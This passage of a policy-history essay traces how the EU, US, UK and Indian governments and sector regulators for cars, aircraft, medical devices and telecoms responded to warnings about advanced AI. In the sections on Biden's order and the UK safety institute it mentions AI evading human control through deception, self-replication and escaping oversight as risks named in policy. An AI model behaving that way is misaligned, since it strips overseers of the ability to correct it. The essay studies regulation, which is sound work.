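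The Act gives the main responsibility to the product-safety side. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider and must meet the high-risk requirements. The AI Office has exclusive power over systems built by the same company as their underlying model, but this power does not extend to products listed in Annex I or to critical infrastructure, and so excludes all four sectors considered here. The omnibus also creates a category of competence for notified bodies that assess systems built on general-purpose models, so the legislators expected product assessors to encounter such systems.

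The law helps the product maker get information. Every model provider must document its model's abilities and limits for the companies that build on it. Under Article 25, a supplier and the maker of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original firm must disclose the known ways its system fails and allow targeted testing. Companies that break these rules can now be fined. These rules partly solve the problem of rented models that the FDA's advisers struggled with.

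A firm can, however, avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious AI company might well put that in its standard terms. That would keep its product out of some devices, while other devices could still be built on models whose makers are willing to cooperate.

The larger gap concerns cars and aircraft, because Article 25 does not apply to high-risk systems in Section B. Articles 102 to 109 do not bring it in later, because they refer only to requirements for the system itself, such as data quality and human oversight, and not to suppliers' duties. A carmaker that builds a driving system on a general-purpose model would still receive the basic documentation that every model provider owes its customers, but any further access or help would depend on its contract. A device maker has a legal claim to that help, but could lose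 it if devices move to Section B, unless legislators write an equivalent into device law.

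## From 2023: governments respond to the extinction warnings and instruct their regulators

While the EU negotiated the AI Act, the United States and Britain mostly worked with the laws they already had. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and early in 2024 British ministers wrote to their regulators. By the time of the letters, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names loss of control as a danger. The requests these two governments made, and the responses they received, should show whether instructions from central government can get that warning to the people who approve cars, aircraft and medical devices.

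### What Biden ordered

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. Its three examples of such a threat are powerful cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

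Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and test results, including any tests for "self-replication or propagation". The US government took up the warning, in that the White House named the danger in distinctive words and required companies to report on it.

Until Commerce chose a better threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was ten times the EU's figure, so the 10,000 chips that would reach the EU threshold in 29 days would need about 290. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³ operations, which the same chips would pass in about seven hours. Officials presumably feared that even a small model of this kind could help someone design a pathogen.

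A different part of the order covers the sector regulators. The FDA is part of the health department, and the FAA and NHTSA are part of the transportation department, so Biden could give those departments tasks and deadlines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, is an independent agency. The order excludes such agencies from its definition of "agency" and only encourages them to act.

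| Task | Deadline | What followed by January 2025 | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: make developers of the largest models report | 90 days | Reports from January 2024; a permanent rule proposed that September but not finished | Evasion of human control, weapons, cyberattacks |
| Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure: assess AI risks in their sectors | 90 days, then yearly | Nine agencies, including health and transportation, sent assessments to Homeland Security | Not published |
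| Homeland Security: write guidelines for infrastructure owners | 180 days | Guidelines in April 2024 | Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, badly designed AI |
| Health: form a task force and write a strategic plan | 90 days, then a year | Plan published on 10 January 2025 | Mostly harms to patients, such as bias and unsafe care |
| Transportation: have its technology council, advisers and research agency study AI | 30 to 180 days | Public request for comments in May 2024 | Safety and security of transport |
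| FCC: consider AI in radio spectrum, network security and unwanted calls | None | Ruling in February 2024 that limits on artificial voices in automated calls cover AI | Fraud and nuisance |

Evasion of human control appears only in the row about companies that build models. The order's section on patients and passengers refers only once to its section on dangerous models, which covers biological weapons. It required the health department's strategy for AI in drug development to consider risks that officials identified under that section. Biden asked for nothing similar on medical devices, cars or aircraft. The instruction on drug development seems to have had little effect. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI in drug applications, but it deals with whether a model's output is credible enough to support a decision about a drug.

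People who had signed the extinction statement also advised on critical infrastructure. The order created an AI Safety and Security Board under Homeland Security, whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the chief executive of Delta Air Lines. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, which recommends that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and align them with human values. It recommends that infrastructure owners keep up their cybersecurity, protect customers' data and be open about how they use AI. An airline or phone company following this advice would have no reason to ask whether a model might evade its operators, because checking for that was the developer's job.

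Homeland Security's guidelines for infrastructure owners were voluntary, but the order gave the White House and the agencies 240 days to take steps towards making them compulsory. That period ended in late December 2024, less than four weeks before Biden left office, and no general mandate followed.

A president can hurry an agency but cannot give it new legal powers. Rulemaking generally begins when Congress delegates authority, according to *Federal Regulation* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Within that authority, an agency may start work on a rule because of an accident, a petition, a new technology or a presidential directive. GAO also found weaknesses in the agencies the order relied on. The transportation department had not told the public about its technology council's progress. FDA officials wanted updated powers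 over AI medical devices but had not clearly told Congress which changes to the law they needed, so the agency seems unlikely to ask for powers over general AI.

### After the order was gone

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later the White House told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to write an action plan for AI.

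The parts about advanced AI depended most on the order, so they were the most easily lost. The reporting duty lapsed, and Homeland Security dismissed the members of its AI board along with those of its other advisory committees. Work with another legal basis survived. The FDA's guidance on change plans took its definition of AI from the order but is based on the 2022 device law, and the FCC's ruling on automated calls is based on a law from 1991. AI policy made by sector regulators was therefore more durable than policy made by the White House, though it reflected very little of the extinction warnings.

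The action plan, published in July 2025, still addressed the risks of advanced AI. It asked the Commerce Department to test the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called for research into controlling AI systems. Its requests to regulators were about adoption. It suggested that the FDA and others help companies try out AI tools under supervision, and told agencies to look for rules that hold AI back. In December 2025 another order asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Biden wanted regulators to manage the harms of AI in their sectors and Trump wanted them to remove obstacles to it, but neither asked car, aircraft or device regulators to consider the risk of losing control of AI.

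### Britain's five principles

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, only a week after the letter asking for a six-month pause and too soon to have been a response to it. The government set out five principles, without legal force, and asked existing regulators to apply them. It decided against a new AI law or a new regulator.

| Principle | What it asks for | A regulator's example |
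|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI works reliably and securely, and people keep assessing its risks | Cybersecurity guidance for medical software |
| Transparency and explainability | People can find out how a system works, as far as is appropriate | A device maker states what its software is for |
| Fairness | AI does not discriminate unfairly or undermine legal rights | Airport face recognition works for every skin colour |
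| Accountability and governance | Someone is responsible for what the AI does | A drone company answers for a crash |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful decision | An airline can query a safety recommendation from an AI |

The medical examples come from the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024). The aviation examples come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's paper on its AI principles (2024) and from a later summary of the authority's strategy.

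The principle of safety, security and robustness does not exclude advanced AI, and a regulator could read "people keep assessing its risks" as covering a system that evades its operators. But the white paper assigned unlikely, very severe risks to a central government team, and gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example. This division of work between central government and regulators therefore predates both the extinction statement and the AI Safety Institute.

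The white paper named no regulators either. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a minister explained that because AI affects so many regulators, the government instead encouraged all of them to consider the principles within their remits.

### What the regulators wrote back

In February 2024 UK ministers asked a number of regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April. The government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 that did so. The request covered their progress, their capability, and the AI-related risks "in the sectors and activities they regulate", so a regulator could answer it completely without considering general AI.

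| Sector | Response | Risks discussed | Advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Ofcom, March 2024 | Fake media, personalised content and prices, network security | No loss of control; some misuse, such as better malware |
| Medicine | MHRA, April 2024 | Bias, misuse by confused users, devices that change, fake medicines | None |
| Aviation | Not on the list; the Civil Aviation Authority published its own principles | Unfairness, unclear responsibility, unreliable systems | Not among its examples |
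| Cars | No vehicle regulator on the list | – | – |

The telecoms regulator's reply, Ofcom (2024), explains its choice of risks most clearly. Ofcom concentrates on the services people use "rather than the underlying technologies". It can order a phone company to block numbers that fraudsters use, and it must check that networks are secure. So it discusses AI that imitates a relative's voice on the phone, AI that finds weaknesses in a network, and badly written AI code that uses so much bandwidth that systems fail. Some of these risks could be serious, but each involves either a person misusing AI or AI that works badly.

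The MHRA treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. Its reply lists existing or planned device rules under each of the five principles. It also describes AI as a tool for the agency's own staff, for example to check whether applications are complete. The agency had about three full-time staff working on AI devices and expected to have seven or eight within a year. Ofcom had about 60 AI experts. Lack of expertise might explain why the MHRA did not discuss advanced AI, but it is a poor explanation for Ofcom.

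The UK Civil Aviation Authority promised to follow the government's approach and report on how well it worked in aviation. Its *UK regulator unveils new AI strategy* lists reliability, trust and safety as the issues to settle. Vehicle officials had other instructions because Parliament was finishing a law on self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a demanding standard that concerns only driving.

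The five principles reached the regulators almost unchanged. Ofcom and the MHRA reprinted them in nearly the same words, and the Civil Aviation Authority based its strategy on them. The warning about advanced AI did not reach the regulators by the same route because ministers had not sent it.

### A separate institute for the gravest risks

Ministers had set up a separate body to deal with the warning. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on general-purpose models with £100 million of funding, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, helping with biological weapons, and acting without human control. The institute was not a regulator and could not stop a company from releasing a model. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

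The UK government (2024) described this division of work between its AI safety institute and its regulators in a letter to MPs. It quoted praise for the institute and Yoshua Bengio's praise for an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, then described a "proportionate, context-based approach" for the regulators. The United States divided the work similarly by creating its own AI safety institute inside the Commerce Department.

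The case for this, much as for the EU's AI Office, is that few people can do this kind of testing, so it makes sense to keep them together.

This division of work explains the British replies of 2024 fairly well. Ministers had given advanced risks to the safety institute and asked the other bodies about their own sectors. It is weaker as a general explanation for regulators' silence, because NHTSA in 2016 and the FDA in 2019 also left out general AI, before any safety institute existed. Neither Ofcom nor the MHRA mentioned the institute in its reply to ministers. The closest either came was Ofcom's promise to work with the government's central AI risk team. Probably, regulators were already in the habit of leaving out general AI, and the institute gave them a good reason to continue.

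The institute's findings can still reach a regulator when they concern something the regulator already handles. In June 2026 Ofcom, which is responsible for secure networks, cited the institute's tests of how well AI models can hack (Ofcom, 2026). In 2024 ministers had asked regulators to analyse risks, but Ofcom wrote its 2026 paper because the government had asked it to show how it was supporting economic growth.

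### Regulators as models for a new agency

People who warned about advanced AI often mentioned sector regulators, but usually as models for a new regulator they wanted created. The lawyer Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", which circulated from 2016, proposed a new federal agency that would classify algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, and would have to approve the most dangerous before anyone could use them. Tutt's scale runs from simple programs that follow fixed instructions up to algorithms that match human intelligence and superintelligent ones that can repeatedly improve themselves.

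In July 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI threatened civilisation in a way that car accidents, air crashes, faulty drugs and bad food never had. He complained that governments usually regulate only after many people have been hurt. The following month he wrote that cars, planes, food and drugs are regulated because they can endanger the public, and that AI should be too. Musk ran a car company that regularly dealt with NHTSA, but he made this argument to politicians and the public.

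In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. At the same hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies release a system widely. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and argued for rules on particular uses of AI. In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with licensing as one way to enforce them.

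These proposals rely on a requirement that a product be approved before it reaches the public, as the FDA must approve a medicine. AI laboratories faced no such requirement, and only Congress could create one. It therefore made sense to present the FDA and FAA to legislators as examples. But a call for "an FDA for AI" gave FDA officials nothing to do.

Three organisations studied how well the comparison holds. *Mission critical* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, just before the Bletchley summit, argues that no industry is a perfect analogue for AI but that medicine, transport and food have useful lessons. In those sectors, safety means that products work as intended, that their risks are proportionate and that the public can trust them. The institute used this to criticise what it saw as the summit's very narrow idea of safety, centred on "extreme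 risks", whereas Musk had cited the same regulators as a reason to take extreme risks seriously. It pointed out that many harms come from how a system works in a particular setting, such as a benefits office, and not from the underlying model's capabilities.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, examined the FDA model in more detail and found several practical difficulties.

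- It is hard to say which companies such an agency would cover. Walmart develops some AI for itself, and many other firms adapt models they have bought.
- The order's computing threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so the reporting duty would have missed every system already on the market.
- According to one estimate, fees from the companies it regulates pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. An AI agency with the same arrangement would depend on some of the richest companies in the world.
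- In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would have to spell out a new agency's powers.

The last difficulty also affects existing agencies. If the FDA claimed that a general chatbot was a medical device, a court would now decide for itself whether the law supported the claim. This gives officials another reason to stay well within their remit, though it doesn't explain what they did before 2024.

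In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked whether the FDA was the right agency to copy. They thought researchers had been choosing examples by intuition, and they scored American agencies on five measures: how many restrictions they impose, how many staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, how often their rules mention assessing risk, and how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty.

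The Environmental Protection Agency had the highest combined score, nearly twice that of the Federal Reserve, which came second. The FDA, FAA and FCC were also in the top 5 per cent. On uncertainty, the FAA was in the 98th percentile, but the FDA and FCC were at zero. This counts against the idea of an FDA for AI, because uncertainty is the main problem with advanced AI. However, the measure is crude because it counts words in regulations, and the FDA clearly deals with uncertainty when it reviews a clinical trial.

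Anderson-Samways and colleagues cautioned that a high score is a reason to study an agency, not an endorsement of it. They also tried to measure how much attention agencies pay to unlikely disasters, the quality most closely related to the extinction warnings, but dropped the measure because they could not get valid results.

None of this work fully solves the problem of intended use. A licensing agency for general models would have to test for dangerous abilities instead, as the AI Safety Institute does, and set a limit for each. There is no agreed limit for deception comparable to aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

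### Whether talk of extinction diverted attention

Many critics believe the warnings did harm by drawing officials away from problems that AI was already causing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes this argument for AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on the effects of automated decisions. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. In this account, AI companies achieve the same result by talking about much larger future harms. This talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

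The main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In a September 2023 speech, she repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later, and that official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 did not include the collapse of society.

The example is weaker than it looks. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed to postpone and loosen the AI Act, and it blamed missing standards. Contrary to the argument, the warnings of 2023 helped to add duties on model makers to the Act, and some AI companies lobbied against those duties. The subject was not new to governments either. A White House report of October 2016 described a scenario in which superintelligent machines make humans extinct, and concluded that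 such concerns should have little effect on current policy.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the diversion argument into steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that even if the talk did attract investment, more money for AI doesn't necessarily mean less attention to its harms. It accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

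Experiments on the public also count against the argument. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became no less worried about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), campaigners for stronger AI rules tested messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the most effective themes for mobilising them. Existential risk was the least effective in every demographic group, so it is unlikely to be crowding out the other messages.

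But the public does not set a regulator's agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that when an issue matters little to voters, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

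The British replies and the American order provide some evidence about regulators' attention, and it does not support the critics. Ofcom and the MHRA wrote about fraud, bias, deepfakes and faulty devices, the subjects that the critics said talk of extinction had pushed aside. Biden's order has long sections on discrimination, workers, patients and privacy.

The critics have a better case on money. The British government gave its taskforce on general-purpose models £100 million, and in February 2024 it offered regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills, which is less than £800,000 each if shared equally among the 13 on its list. The two sums paid for different things, testing the largest models is expensive, and nobody can show that ministers would otherwise have given the £100 million to regulators. But the MHRA had about three people covering every AI medical device in the country,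 and a small part of the £100 million would have made a large difference to it.

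## July 2023: India's telecoms regulator cites superintelligence and asks for new powers

In July 2023, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) raised the subject of advanced AI without being asked. British ministers had not asked their regulators about it either, and those regulators did not bring it up. TRAI quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and reprinted part of the letter calling for a six-month pause. It gave superintelligence as one reason to regulate AI across the whole economy, and proposed that it should be the regulator.

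Some of TRAI's key sentences match a 2019 paper by the American law professor Gary Marchant almost word for word. Marchant had used them to argue that this kind of regulation would not work.

### A question about phone networks

In June 2019 India's telecoms department asked the regulator, TRAI, how AI and very large datasets could improve service quality, radio spectrum management, and network security and reliability. TRAI held a conference with industry in 2020. In August 2022 it asked for comments on its *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*.

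Most of the risks in the consultation paper are familiar, such as biased data, tampering with training data, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. TRAI's warning to operators about "loss of direct control" presumably referred to companies letting software run their networks, since it was listed next to poor returns on investment.

Two passages come closer to discussing advanced AI. One, which TRAI credits to a study for the European Parliament, mentions the longer-term concern that AI systems could reach or exceed human abilities. The other, in a beginner's guide to types of AI, describes conscious machines as theoretical for now and calls self-aware AI the ultimate goal of AI research and "also a regulatory challenge". In its questions about risk, TRAI names privacy, security, bias and unethical use, but does not follow up either point.

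But TRAI was already considering a new institution nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT. It said in its consultation paper that an authority "may be required" to write guidelines and check compliance, and that India would probably need a new law on AI. The idea of an authority therefore did not come from ChatGPT or the letter.

### What TRAI added in 2023

TRAI sent its answer to the government on 20 July 2023. *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (TRAI, 2023) covers the original question and suggests, for example, that AI could help stop fraudsters from collecting large numbers of SIM cards. But much of it is about regulating AI in every sector. In the covering letter, TRAI (2023) explains that it could not treat telecoms in isolation because AI also affects health care, finance, transport and farming.

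In a new passage on the need for regulation, TRAI first discusses bias, unexplained decisions, surveillance and disinformation. It then quotes Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race", followed by two long quotations from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the first, Harari worries about dictators who could use AI to monitor everyone. In the second, he argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can make decisions, including decisions about its own development: "Nukes cannot make better nukes but AI can make better AI". Finally, TRAI reprints a paragraph of the March 2023 letter, including the question of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

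The dates show that this material did not come from the consultation. Written comments closed in early November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and TRAI held its public discussion in February 2023, a month before the letter. TRAI lists 20 organisations and individuals who sent comments. Most are phone companies, technology firms and trade associations, and none is a group that campaigns on advanced AI. The IEEE's standards association, which had published the 2016 chapter on superintelligence, did respond, but by then it had dropped that chapter from its guidance.

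Some of the passage more likely came from news coverage. The file contains links to articles by the BBC, HuffPost and The Conversation that do not appear in TRAI's footnotes, which suggests that staff pasted in text from the web. For the pause letter, however, TRAI cites the Future of Life Institute's own website in a footnote, which is direct evidence that the letter reached a sector regulator.

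TRAI also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in June 2023 had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for controlling AI. TRAI then recommended a global AI agency, but one that would support the "development, standardization and responsible use" of AI. That is closer to the work of the telecoms industry's international bodies than to that of the atomic agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

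### Wording shared with Marchant's paper

Marchant, of Arizona State University, studies how the law deals with new technologies. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) is about soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and similar measures that set expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce. The table compares some of his sentences with TRAI's.

| Subject | Marchant, 2019 | TRAI, 2023 |
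|---|---|---|
| Public confidence | Soft law does not give "the same reassurance to the public" as regulation | Self-regulation does not give "the same assurance to the public" |
| Reach of AI | It crosses "multiple industries, government agency jurisdictions, and stakeholder groups", so a coordinated response is difficult | The same three items, as a reason to consider one set of rules for every sector |
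| Risks outside every agency's remit | Unemployment caused by technology, human-machine relationships, biased algorithms and "existential risks from future super-intelligence" | The same list in the same order, without unemployment |
| Competition between countries | Governments are "reluctant to impede innovation" | It is "not advisable to impede innovation" |

The sentences on public confidence end with the same 19 words. TRAI's descriptions of two voluntary schemes, the IEEE's ethics initiative and an industry group called the Partnership on AI, also follow Marchant's closely. Both texts list the same six technology companies as founders of the partnership and the same four charities as later members, in the same order, though TRAI changed "Facebook" to "Meta".

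Coincidence can't explain this much overlap. TRAI does not credit Marchant for any of these sentences, and its footnotes to the two schemes lead to the schemes' own websites. TRAI's staff may have copied the paper itself or another text that had already borrowed from it, possibly one of Marchant's own, since academics often reuse their wording. No such text is known, and it would have to contain material from several parts of the 2019 paper, so direct copying seems more likely. Either way, the phrase about superintelligence almost certainly came from outside telecoms regulation.

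It is unclear why TRAI left out unemployment. It did not avoid the subject entirely, since the paragraph it reprinted from the pause letter includes the question of whether we should "automate away all the jobs". TRAI may have considered jobs another ministry's responsibility, or an editor may have shortened the list.

### An argument turned around

Marchant was replying to people who wanted to regulate AI like aircraft or medicines, and his paper opens with a 2017 tweet in which Elon Musk asked for exactly that. His argument against it runs roughly as follows:

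1. AI is used in so many industries that agencies would struggle to coordinate their rules.
2. Many of its risks fall outside the powers of any existing agency.
3. AI develops faster than governments can write rules, and nobody knows where it is heading.
4. Governments do not want to slow down their own companies while other countries compete with them.
5. Comprehensive regulation is therefore unlikely for some time, and soft law will have to fill most of the gap.

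Marchant accepted that soft law was a second-best solution. Responsible companies follow it while others ignore it, and some firms adopt a code mainly to look good. He suggested enforcing it indirectly. For example, insurers could refuse to cover a company that does not manage its AI risks, and research funders could attach conditions to their grants. He and the ethicist Wendell Wallach also proposed a committee to coordinate the many competing codes.

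TRAI used Marchant's first two points to argue for a single regulator with power over every sector. It used the third and fourth to argue that this regulator should be strict only about high-risk uses. It also used his admission that soft law does not reassure the public to argue against relying on self-regulation.

TRAI's conclusion was defensible, because a government can create an agency to handle a risk that no existing agency is responsible for. Marchant's prediction was also about the short term, and by 2023 the EU was well on the way to passing a comprehensive law. But TRAI did not answer his third point, that a new authority might be as slow as the old ones. It repeated his statement that AI's future is "highly uncertain" and, in the same section, asked for a regulator "immediately".

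The case shows that shared wording alone does not prove that a policy was copied. This looks like copying on Dolowitz and Marsh's scale, but TRAI copied only the words and used them to support the policy Marchant had argued against.

### The money behind the paper

Marchant's paper appeared in AI Pulse, a series from the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported the series. In May 2017 the foundation had given the law school $1,536,222 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

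The chain therefore runs from a foundation worried about advanced AI to a law school, then to a paper that mentions existential risk, and finally to an Indian regulator. This shows that money intended for research on advanced AI can affect the wording of a telecoms document six years later in another country, without anyone from the field meeting the regulator.

The gift is not evidence that anybody planned this. It came 20 months before the paper and six years before TRAI's recommendations. Marchant worked at a different university and had written about the governance of new technologies for years. He mentions existential risk only twice, both times in a list, and he opposed the kind of regulator that TRAI wanted. His paper would therefore have been an unlikely choice for a foundation that hoped to persuade India to create an AI authority.

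This case only partly meets Evans's definition of policy transfer, because TRAI's intention is harder to judge. TRAI deliberately used the warnings to support its argument, but nobody outside the organisation knows who chose the sentences or whether that person was worried about superintelligence. The official may have been looking for a good paragraph on gaps between agencies and found one that also mentioned superintelligence.

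### Chatbots in the low-risk column

TRAI wanted to call the new body the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. It would write binding rules for high-risk uses of AI, define principles of responsible AI, and run trials in which companies could test products under supervision. A table in the TRAI paper suggests which principles should apply to which uses:

| Principle | High-risk use, such as a public health system | Low-risk use, such as a chatbot |
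|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Yes | No |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Yes | No |
| Transparency and explainability | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness, security and safety | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | No |

The pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model behind the most advanced chatbot of the day. TRAI quoted the letter at length, then gave a chatbot as its example of a low-risk product, which would not have to meet the principle of safety. TRAI's table is only a suggestion, and a chatbot that answers questions about phone bills probably is low-risk. But TRAI was classifying uses of AI, as the EU did in its first draft of the AI Act, while the letter's warning was about the models themselves.

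None of the authority's proposed functions deals with a system that escapes human control. The authority would not test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, track large training runs or have the power to stop one. By the definitions used for the other regulators, TRAI reframed the warning. It named existential risk, but the action it recommended was aimed at biased credit decisions, unsafe health software and poor use of data.

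### TRAI proposes itself

TRAI asks for an "independent statutory authority". Two paragraphs later, it argues that too many such bodies would cause confusion, and that Parliament should therefore amend the TRAI Act and give the work to TRAI.

On 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, TRAI had recommended a council to promote the digitisation, sharing and sale of data. In July 2023 it proposed renaming this council the AI authority and giving it more functions. Eight of the 12 subjects on which the authority would make recommendations to the government were about data. It would also have designed incentives for selling data and written the rules for using it ethically, two jobs that could easily conflict.

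This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. TRAI had its solution by the end of 2022, and the alarm of early 2023 made it urgent. The existential risk argument was particularly useful to a telecoms regulator, because when no existing agency is responsible for a danger, any of them can cite it as a reason to extend its own powers.

TRAI's request can also be read more charitably. TRAI had spent four years on the subject, India had no AI regulator, and expanding an existing organisation is usually cheaper and quicker than building a new one. TRAI also wanted open consultation on all of the authority's decisions. It could have believed its argument and also stood to benefit from it. The documents show that the wish for a new body came before the warnings, but not whether TRAI's belief in its argument came before its interest in the outcome.

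### What the industry wanted

The companies had mostly asked for less regulation. According to TRAI's summary of their comments, many thought it was too early to regulate AI in telecoms, and some wanted to leave its adoption to the market, especially once India had a data protection law. One argued that a regulator should step in only after a clear market failure had affected consumers. Others accepted rules for high-risk uses, such as those that affect a person's access to food, water, health care or credit.

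The technology trade association NASSCOM and DSCI, a data protection body it set up, argued in a joint submission that a universal definition of AI would be counterproductive because the term covers such different things. TRAI agreed that there was no accepted definition, but adopted a broad working one.

A few industry respondents had suggested a "multi-stakeholder" body of experts, without legal powers, that would write principles after consulting companies. TRAI adopted the idea but recommended that the body advise the new regulator instead. Six of its seats would go to government departments, four to industry, two to researchers, one to a lawyer and one to a cybersecurity expert, with up to two more for other suitable people.

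### The government chooses guidelines

TRAI's recommendations do not bind the government, which had shown little interest in an AI regulator. In 2021 its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, had recommended that existing regulators keep overseeing AI in their own sectors, with help from an advisory council. In April 2023 the electronics ministry told Parliament it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Parliament passed a data protection law in August 2023, as many of the companies had wanted.

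Two years later the government had still not decided on TRAI's proposal. In August 2025 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said the recommendations were with the government and pointed to research projects on testing whether AI is trustworthy, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025).

The electronics ministry gave its answer in the India AI Governance Guidelines, which it published in November 2025, although Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) dates them to February 2026. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI but recommend no separate AI law for now. Much as in Britain, existing regulators keep their sectors, a government group coordinates them, and an AI safety institute does the technical work.

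India chose mostly voluntary guidance and a coordinating group, which is closer to what Marchant recommended than to what TRAI proposed using his sentences. There is no sign that the government took the idea from him, and NITI Aayog's 2021 advice is enough to explain it.

TRAI has since returned to its own sector, publishing draft guidelines on AI in telecoms networks and services on 30 October 2026 and inviting comments until 27 November. The draft is based on the seven principles in the national guidelines (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). Phone companies would need board-approved AI policies and would have to sort their AI systems by risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. They would also have to set up internal committees to govern AI (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*).

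Under the draft, companies would have to report serious AI failures to TRAI and would be responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) names Airtel, Jio and Vodafone among the companies affected. The rules would give a phone company a strong reason to ask its suppliers how their systems can fail. The draft does not yet set deadlines for the reports.

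Lahoti had explained the thinking behind such rules at an industry event in September. He said people must still be able to intervene as networks become more autonomous. He wanted companies to know whether they could quickly override a wrong decision and keep services running if the AI stopped working, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). TRAI had quoted a question about losing control of civilisation in 2023, but by 2026 its chairman was talking about control of a phone network, which TRAI can regulate without new powers.

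## From 2017: other telecoms bodies take up development, fraud and network security

TRAI was unusual in giving superintelligence as a reason to act. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, has presented AI mainly as a way to help poorer countries develop. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, treated a cloned voice as telephone fraud. ETSI, a European telecoms standards institute, wrote requirements for protecting AI systems from attackers.

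### AI for Good

The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits between countries. It also writes technical standards, called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a government makes them law. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a summit in Geneva on using AI for health care, farming, disaster warnings and other UN goals. The July 2026 summit and a related forum drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

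Prominent people who warn about advanced AI have spoken there. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the 2015 letter and both 2023 warnings, took part in July 2023. Geoffrey Hinton gave an interview at the 2024 summit, a year after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The ITU's staff and many of its delegates have therefore had good opportunities to hear the warning. The ITU's member states passed resolutions on AI in the same years, and these can be checked for signs of the warning.

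### What the member states agreed

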